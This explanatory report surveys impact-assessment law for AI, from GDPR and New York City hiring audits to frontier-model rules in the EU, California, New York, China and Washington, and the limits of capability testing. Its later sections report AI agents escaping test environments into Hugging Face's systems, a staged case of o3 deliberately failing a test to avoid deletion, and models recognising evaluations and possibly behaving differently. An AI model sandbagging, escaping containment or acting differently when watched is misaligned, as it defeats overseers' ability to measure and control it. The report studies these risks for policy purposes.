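The European Union's main assessment requirement also covers private companies. Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to write a data protection impact assessment before they use personal data in ways likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The organisation describes what it plans to do, why it needs the data, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the risks. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the national data protection authority, which can forbid the plan. The organisation must also carry out a review if the risk changes. The requirement is still in force, and breaches can be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But organisations don't have to publish these assessments, which Reisman and colleagues considered a serious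 gap.

The EU's AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or some kinds of insurance (Scott, 2025, *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT*). Before first using a high-risk system, an organisation must identify who could be harmed, who will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. It must then notify a regulator. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it until December 2027.

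In April 2025, the US White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for government decisions with significant legal, material or safety effects. Dave and colleagues note that it replaced an earlier memorandum but kept the requirements for impact assessments, human oversight and continuous monitoring. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and they must stop using any system that does not meet the requirements unless they grant it a waiver. Because M-25-21 is a memorandum and not a statute, a later administration could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

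Colorado tried to apply a similar duty to private businesses. Its 2024 law would have required many companies to assess, every year, AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before any company had to write an assessment. The new law, due to start in January 2027, is narrower and relies on notices and explanations instead of annual assessments.

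### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has produced better evidence of how private employers respond to required assessments. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a law on automated hiring and promotion tools. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

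The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum. The employer's duty is purely procedural, since it must publish the ratio but may then keep using the tool.

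For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to job seekers from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human's conclusion. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this test, so a company whose recruiters look at a program's rankings alongside other information can decide that it is exempt without telling anyone. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no tool, considers itself exempt or is ignoring the law.

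Employers also have a reason not to disclose a poor impact ratio, because it could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination. The fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500. Each day of use can count as a separate violation, so the fines could add up to a large sum, but only if the city finds the violation.

The city did little to find violations. The state comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a report published in December 2025. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and received two in about two years. Few complaints are to be expected when few candidates know that a program rejected them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls to the city's helpline, and staff failed to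 direct three-quarters of the calls to the right department.

More inspections would help, but inspectors would still have to investigate every employer that posts nothing. The AI Now proposal would have reduced this problem by requiring each agency to publish its definition of automated decision systems even if it believed it had none, so that outsiders could dispute its reasoning. New York could similarly require large employers to say whether they use a hiring tool and, if they think it is exempt, why.

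### What assessments measure and who writes them

The New York ratio also illustrates a more general criticism. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf and colleagues argue that an "impact" is a stand-in for a harm, chosen because assessors can measure it. The measurement may then improve while people suffer the same harm. The city's ratios cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. They also don't show whether a tool picks good workers, so an employer that chose candidates at random would tend to get excellent ratios.

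Every assessment has to use some proxy measures, but reviewers can replace bad ones. American air pollution standards, for example, moved from measuring visible smoke to measuring fine particles. Metcalf and colleagues want the people at risk to help choose the measures, which seems more useful than having officials add more questions to a form.

Andrew Selbst, an American law professor, worries more about who writes the assessment. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), he explains that regulators need a company's help because the company knows its own system best. But a company may gain little by finding a problem and create a legal risk by writing it down, so its managers and lawyers are likely to turn an open-ended inquiry into routine paperwork. Selbst still supports requiring assessments, partly because even imperfect ones could show regulators how companies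 make decisions and help them write better rules. Regulators have to receive the assessments to learn from them, and regulators in New York had little to read.

Christian Sandvig, who studies algorithms at the University of Michigan, told Canadian legislators that many scandals over algorithms involved results that nobody would have wanted. In the testimony, published by openparliament.ca, he accepted that an assessment might have made some of the developers think harder, but feared that a large share of harms can't be foreseen.

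That is a strong argument against relying only on a study before launch, but some harms that nobody foresaw could have been foreseen. A developer can test whether a face recognition program makes more errors on darker skin without first guessing why it might. For harms that really are unforeseeable, a regulator needs monitoring and later review. New York's audits have faults, but they can use records of whom a tool actually selected, so they depend less on foresight.

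### Ball's dentist

Dean Ball, an American writer on technology policy, argues in *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI* (Hyperdimensional, late 2024) that assessments suit older, narrow systems but not general-purpose models. He accepts that a bank might reasonably assess a model it trains on past loans, because the records may reflect old discrimination, the model has one purpose, and adopting it already takes a good deal of time and money.

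He then imagines a dentist who asks a general-purpose model for help with invoices and routine paperwork. Within a minute, the model has completed the forms and designed a system to automate most of the office's paperwork. It has also analysed patient records and built a pricing model that it predicts will raise revenue by 11 to 14 per cent. Ball argues that a law like Colorado's would require the dentist to describe the system's purpose and intended uses before she used it, when she barely understands its abilities and can only learn what it is good for by using it.

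The example describes the 2024 Colorado law less accurately than it seems to. The law covered AI that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, so invoices and routine paperwork would generally not have needed an assessment. It also exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from writing one if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. A small dental practice would probably have qualified for this exemption until it used a pricing model built from its patient records.

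That pricing model is much like the bank's loan model. It has one purpose, the dentist can describe it in a sentence, and it could set higher prices for some groups of patients than for others. She could also test it on old records without changing anyone's bill. Canada's directive excludes systems in test environments for much the same reason. A reader commented on Ball's essay that changing a business this much without understanding the system would be irresponsible, whatever the law required.

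Ball's argument is stronger when many people use a general-purpose model every day. A bank might adopt a new loan model every few years, but an office with a general-purpose model could produce several new tools in a week. Staff might not notice which tools affected customers, and any written plan would soon be out of date. Ball expects companies to respond by centralising decisions about AI, discouraging experiments and watching their employees more closely. This is plausible, but nobody has been able to check because Colorado's assessments never took effect. He also thought this kind of law was the most likely to spread across the United States. It hasn't so far. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, and Colorado has abandoned its annual assessments.

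Ball's objection applies most strongly to assessments that require the developer of a general-purpose model to list the model's uses in advance, because the list would be almost endless. It applies less to Canada's assessment, which starts from a particular government decision. A department can describe how it will decide wildfire claims even if its staff use the same model to draft emails. The objection hardly applies to tests of the model itself, such as tests of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The newer duties on frontier developers focus on such risks.

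Ball wants lawmakers to exempt general-purpose models completely and to count only intentional discrimination. The exemption would let an employer avoid the law by ranking job applicants with a chatbot instead of a specialised hiring tool. The intent requirement would exclude Ball's own best case for assessment, since a bank that trains a model on old loan records may discriminate without meaning to. Lawmakers could address much of his objection by requiring assessments for important decisions about people, whatever software is involved, and exempting everyday uses such as paperwork.

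## What must frontier AI developers assess and review today?

Most laws on frontier models largely avoid Ball's objection, because they require developers to assess only a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and escape from human control. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It found that all nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least an edited version, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. The nine differ much more over which models they cover.

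They also differ over what a government can do about a bad result, as the main rules now on the books show:

| Rules | Coverage | When the developer assesses | Who gets the results | When it repeats | Can the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Models above 10²⁵ training operations, or that the European Commission designates | Lighter tests in development, full report by release | The EU's AI Office | Model report every six months for the most capable models; framework yearly | Yes, after release |
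| California, SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | At release, and during internal use | The public; a state office for internal use | Internal use every three months by default; framework yearly | No (procedural duty) |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | At release | The public and a state office | Framework yearly | No (procedural duty) |
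| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of the largest models | As part of a safety framework, with an outside audit | The public, at least in edited form | Regular framework reviews | No (procedural duty) |
| China, generative AI measures | Services for the public that could sway opinion | Before launch | Internet regulators | After major changes | Yes, before launch |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Models with advanced hacking ability; voluntary | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Federal agencies | No interval in the order | Not under the order |

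### Counting operations

Most of these rules use a training-compute threshold. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the model's internal values) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵, operations. This is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well under half of California's.

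In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. CSIS concluded that in practice California's law would cover only their developers, xAI and OpenAI. That count is probably too low, because companies rarely disclose how much computation they used. Anthropic had no model on the list, yet it published a compliance document for the law before the law took effect.

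A small model can also be dangerous. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as posing systemic risk. California's legislators considered but dropped a weaker provision, which would have let the attorney general propose covering smaller developers but required a new law to cover them.

### Europe's reports before release

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The notice can be due before training ends. The developer's main duties are then to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks (severe harms that could spread across the EU), report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. For models already on the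 market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

A company that follows the safety chapter first writes its framework, normally within four weeks of notifying the Commission. In it, the company divides risk into tiers, defined largely by what a model can do, and explains which tiers it considers acceptable. During development, the company runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or before more people get access.

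The company must finish a full assessment before release. The assessment must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and large-scale harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company gathers evidence, works out how the harm might happen, estimates how likely and severe it would be, and compares the result with its risk tiers, leaving a margin for error. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and assess the risk again.

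So the Code contains a substantive duty, but each developer writes its own standard. At a nuclear plant, a national agency does that.

The company puts its findings in a Model Report and sends it to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. The report is due by the time of release, but a company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim version. Outside evaluators must normally test the model. A company can skip outside testing if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Companies need to publish only summaries, and only where these would help to assess or reduce the risks.

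A developer must update the report when it has reason to think the conclusions no longer hold. It must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable replacement is less than a month away. It reviews the framework at least once a year. It must also report serious incidents, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

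A company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so it can do so on the day it delivers the report. But the Commission can demand documents, test the model and request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore stop a model, at least if people haven't already downloaded it.

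The rules are weaker on internal deployment. The Act's preamble suggests that models with systemic risk should always fall under the relevant duties, even if a company uses them only for its own work. But the Model Report isn't due until the model goes on the market, so a company could use a powerful model for its own research for months before the AI Office received a full report on it.

### The American states

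California has dealt with internal deployment more directly in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. None of the newer state bills that CSIS studied includes that requirement.

SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

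A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks, follow it and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses.

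California can't block a model's release if an assessment turns out badly, but it can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the company hides the result, makes false statements about it or breaks its own framework. A company could therefore legally release a dangerous model unless it had promised to hold such a model back. This gives developers a reason to write cautiously worded, flexible frameworks, much as environmental assessors have a reason to make vague predictions.

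*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, defends the basic approach. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose evidence about how well these work. Government bodies can then check the companies' statements and use the evidence to write better rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, also calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes so quickly. This is a sensible argument for a first law, provided that somebody in government has the skill and time to check the companies' statements.

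New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the final text, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law. The main difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Both states shorten this to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

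Illinois's law, SB 315, requires an outside audit, which neither California nor New York does. Both of those states considered making independent evaluation compulsory but dropped the requirement, and California's law requires a developer only to disclose whether it used outside evaluators. A poor audit doesn't give officials the power to stop a release in any of the three states.

### China's check before launch

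China comes closest to an approval regime. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with internet regulators before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. It must assess the service again after major changes. Regulators can refuse registration, and they had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025.

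The assessment deals mainly with content, including political content. The technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, from which testers draw at least 1,000 at random. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable, so a service could pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That error rate may be good enough for insults or inaccurate news, but it would make a very weak test for instructions on making a weapon. The measures also don't apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the Chinese public, including one used only internally.

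South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the European approach. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and send the results to the science ministry.

### Washington's 30-day window

In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a restricted group, because the model could find thousands of weaknesses in major operating systems without human help. According to CSIS, this led the White House to explore government review of models before release, a first for President Trump's current administration. In May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation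 (CAISI), already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, directs officials to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

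The government can have access to the model for up to 30 days before those partners get it. The signed order was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

This review is much narrower than Europe's. The order covers models based on their hacking ability, so it apparently wouldn't cover one that could help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. It doesn't require a second review after release or specify a result that would keep a model off the market. It also states that its provisions on model review can't be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

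The administration finished the framework in early August and has kept it private. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold for covered models is classified, although the order did not classify the framework itself. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the plan leaves out cheaper models that anyone can download.

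On 9 September a group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unavailable the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that on 6 October two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced it. Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the order took effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

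### How voluntary is the review?

A developer can legally decline the review, and the order creates no penalty for refusing. Even in July, though, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted doubts about whether the review was really voluntary.

The best reason for doubt is an export control directive that the government issued on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. CSIS reports that it barred people who weren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The directive didn't depend on the new framework, and it restricted who could use the models without banning them outright. But it showed every large developer that the government could use other laws to cut off much of a model's market. A company that expects to sell its models worldwide would take a serious risk by refusing a 30-day review.

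Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that all the companies at the August meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to the arrangement. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) was describing a bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

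For the largest American developers, then, the review is formally voluntary but largely compulsory in practice. It may be truly optional for everyone else. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports worries that companies outside the meeting would not join because they knew too little about the framework, and developers of the exempt open models don't need to join. Unlike a licence, an unwritten requirement also leaves the public unable to see what standard officials apply, and it may leave a company that fails the review with no decision to challenge in court.

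### The September commitments

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended), give their safety staff enough authority, hire independent assessors and have a board committee review progress. The commitment came with no means of enforcement, though Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding".

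*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies set in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

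The deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has done what it promised. But a company can meet the first one by signing a contract with an auditor, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The deadlines also apply only once, so they don't commit a company to another audit after its next model.

International agreements are vaguer still. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and assess severe risks. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement from November, describes protection from AI's risks as a "collective responsibility" of states, companies and international organisations. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have since signed the Dumfries House Principles,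 ten principles for responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

### What is known about compliance

Before the laws took effect, companies' safety practices were uneven. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The Midas Project, an industry watchdog, graded companies on how well they had kept their Seoul promises, giving Anthropic a B minus and the other leading developers a C or worse. Both groups want stricter safety measures and designed their own scales, so the grades are rough, but the lack of substantial reported testing at four of the seven companies is a clear gap.

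The first public dispute over SB 53 began in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, which it did not believe this one could. It also said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Ambiguous commitments are hard for a regulator to enforce because the company can explain later what it meant.

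Another dispute concerns incidents. In the summer of 2026, AI models broke out of test environments and into other companies' computer systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether SB 53 required a report depends on its definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four parts:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
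- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage doesn't fit the first three. Anyone who thinks developers had to report these incidents must therefore rely mainly on the fourth, which doesn't cover deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". A company could argue that this exception applies because its model was taking a test designed to elicit hacking. Critics could answer that the test was meant to elicit hacking inside a sealed environment, not an escape from it while hiding from monitors.

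The critics' reading of the exception seems better, but to win they would also need to show that the model deceived its developer and that the episode revealed a higher risk of catastrophe. A model can break into a system without deceiving anyone. On the wording alone, many break-ins of this kind probably don't have to be reported, which is an odd result for a law meant to produce early evidence of danger. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Europe's Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, fits such cases more easily.

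Other laws may still apply. Duball reports that a class action over the Hugging Face break-in accuses OpenAI of violating a California law against unauthorised computer access. The lawsuit could reveal facts that no regulator received, but it would be slow.

There is less to report from Europe because the European Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026. Developers also send their full reports to the AI Office privately, so outsiders would struggle to tell good compliance from bad.

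### Bills before Congress

Earlier federal proposals would have gone further than the state laws. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing before release, run by the Department of Energy (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

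By early December there were three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | Who tests | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model |
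| MONITOR Act | Bill from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | The developer must get approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan, a Democrat, among its first cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's duties, which grew with the developer's size and included independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. The bill was also meant to replace differing state rules with one national standard. Trahan's revision would let states set stricter rules, and Obernolte hasn't formally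 joined it.

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would require developers to get the government's agreement before releasing a covered model, which makes it the clearest approval regime of the three.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in regulating a company's internal work. Its evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before release. CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people, such as breaking into a company's network. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office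 of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then expire, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will control the new Congress, but Trump has continued to oppose federal legislation and could veto it. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of the Act's other duties would begin 18 months later. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, routine testing before internal deployment would probably not start until mid-2028.

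## Why is it hard to foresee what an advanced AI system will do?

Almost all of these laws and bills depend on developers being able to predict from test results what harm a model might do. Nobody can tell from an AI model's design how it will behave, so assessors rely on tests, trends and past incidents, which can mislead them in several ways.

### Before training

Screening and scoping should happen early, ideally before a developer pays for a large training run. A language model's loss is fairly easy to predict at that point. The loss is the model's average error at predicting the next token in a text, which is the task it learns from, and it falls smoothly as developers use more computation. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When developers used the computation C efficiently, the loss was proportional to C^−0.05, so ten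 times as much computation cut the loss by about 11 per cent (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation.

To judge what harm a model could do, though, an assessor needs to know whether it will have particular abilities, such as finding weaknesses in software, and not only how low its loss will be. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic showed how abruptly an ability can appear in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 per cent. The same year, Wei and colleagues called such abilities "emergent", meaning that smaller models lacked them and that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating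 from the smaller models' results.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps in ability came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten parts, a model gets each part right with probability p, and it earns credit only if all ten are right. Its score is then p¹⁰, which rises from 0.6 per cent to 11 per cent to 60 per cent as p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95. A tester who gave credit for each part would see steady progress.

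Partial credit can give assessors an earlier warning, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, because many dangerous tasks are all or nothing. A cyberattack that fails at its last step may do no damage, and an assessor still has to guess when every step will work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed published results and found that performance on particular tasks improved predictably with scale in only 39 per cent of cases, and that minor changes to an experiment could alter the pattern completely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still lists possible sudden changes with scale among the limits of its assessment.

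Before training, a developer can roughly estimate how capable a model will be overall, but can't list all the abilities an impact assessment should study. An assessment scoped at that stage therefore has to leave room to add abilities later.

### What a test can miss

Once the model exists, testers can try it on dangerous tasks. The tasks it completes are a lower bound on its ability, because it might complete others if testers gave it different instructions or better tools, or put in more effort.

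How well an AI system performs can depend heavily on how it is prompted. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reports that an OpenAI model solved 17.7 per cent of a set of arithmetic word problems, and 78.7 per cent when the words "Let's think step by step" were added to the prompt. The model itself had not changed, so an assessment without those words would have underestimated its ability on these problems by 61 percentage points.

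Developers now train models to reason at length, so this trick no longer adds much, but using more computation on each problem still helps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had them attempt simulated attacks on computer networks in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). Letting a model process 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved its performance by up to 59 per cent, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

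Further training and better tools can also add abilities cheaply. Davidson and colleagues surveyed such techniques in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023). Most raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and the extra training typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original run. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations is below the EU's threshold, but such a technique could make it perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

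Testers also have little time compared with users, who can keep experimenting for as long as a model is available. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that independent evaluators previously had about five weeks with a model before its release (*AI's alarming new skill*, 2026).

A model may fail a test deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes a staged test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers to a chemistry test, then submitted enough wrong answers to fail. This single staged case shows that sandbagging is possible but doesn't establish how often it happens.

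All this makes the judgement of significance less reliable, because developers make it by comparing test results with the risk tiers in their frameworks. Europe's Code calls for a margin for error, but nobody knows how large a margin to leave for techniques that haven't been invented yet. Testers can at least plot performance against effort. If the curve is still rising at the most effort they can manage, the system's true limit is above their result.

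Tests can also make a model look more useful than it is. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release don't reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in real use. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measured one such gap by having 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks and choosing at random which ones they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, but it made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the figure is out of date, but it still shows why a high score on programming problems is poor evidence of how much a model will help programmers at work.

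### Models that suspect a test

Testers who measure a model's tendencies assume that it would behave similarly in real use, an assumption that is getting harder to defend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

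The rule of three, which drug researchers use, gives a rough idea of how much weaker test evidence could be when a model can recognise tests. If a model never misbehaves in 3,000 runs that resemble real use, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 3 ÷ 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. But suppose the model classified 96 per cent of those runs as tests and behaves better when it does so. Only the other 120 runs show how it behaves when it classifies a situation as real, so the limit rises to 3 ÷ 120, or 2.5 per cent. The testers would need 75,000 runs to get back to 1 in 1,000, and even then the few runs that the model identified as real might not be typical of real use.

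This is a pessimistic example, since a model can consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is. It may also behave the same either way, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much awareness of a test changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The company did report that such awareness seemed to shape a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its automated audits of the model, up from between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. But those choices could have been better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

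Other developers have the same problem. OpenAI acknowledges that its models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, and found that the models reasoned more about their situation during training meant only to improve their abilities. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research found the same awareness in several Chinese models. If ordinary training produces this awareness, it will probably keep increasing unless developers find a way to stop it.

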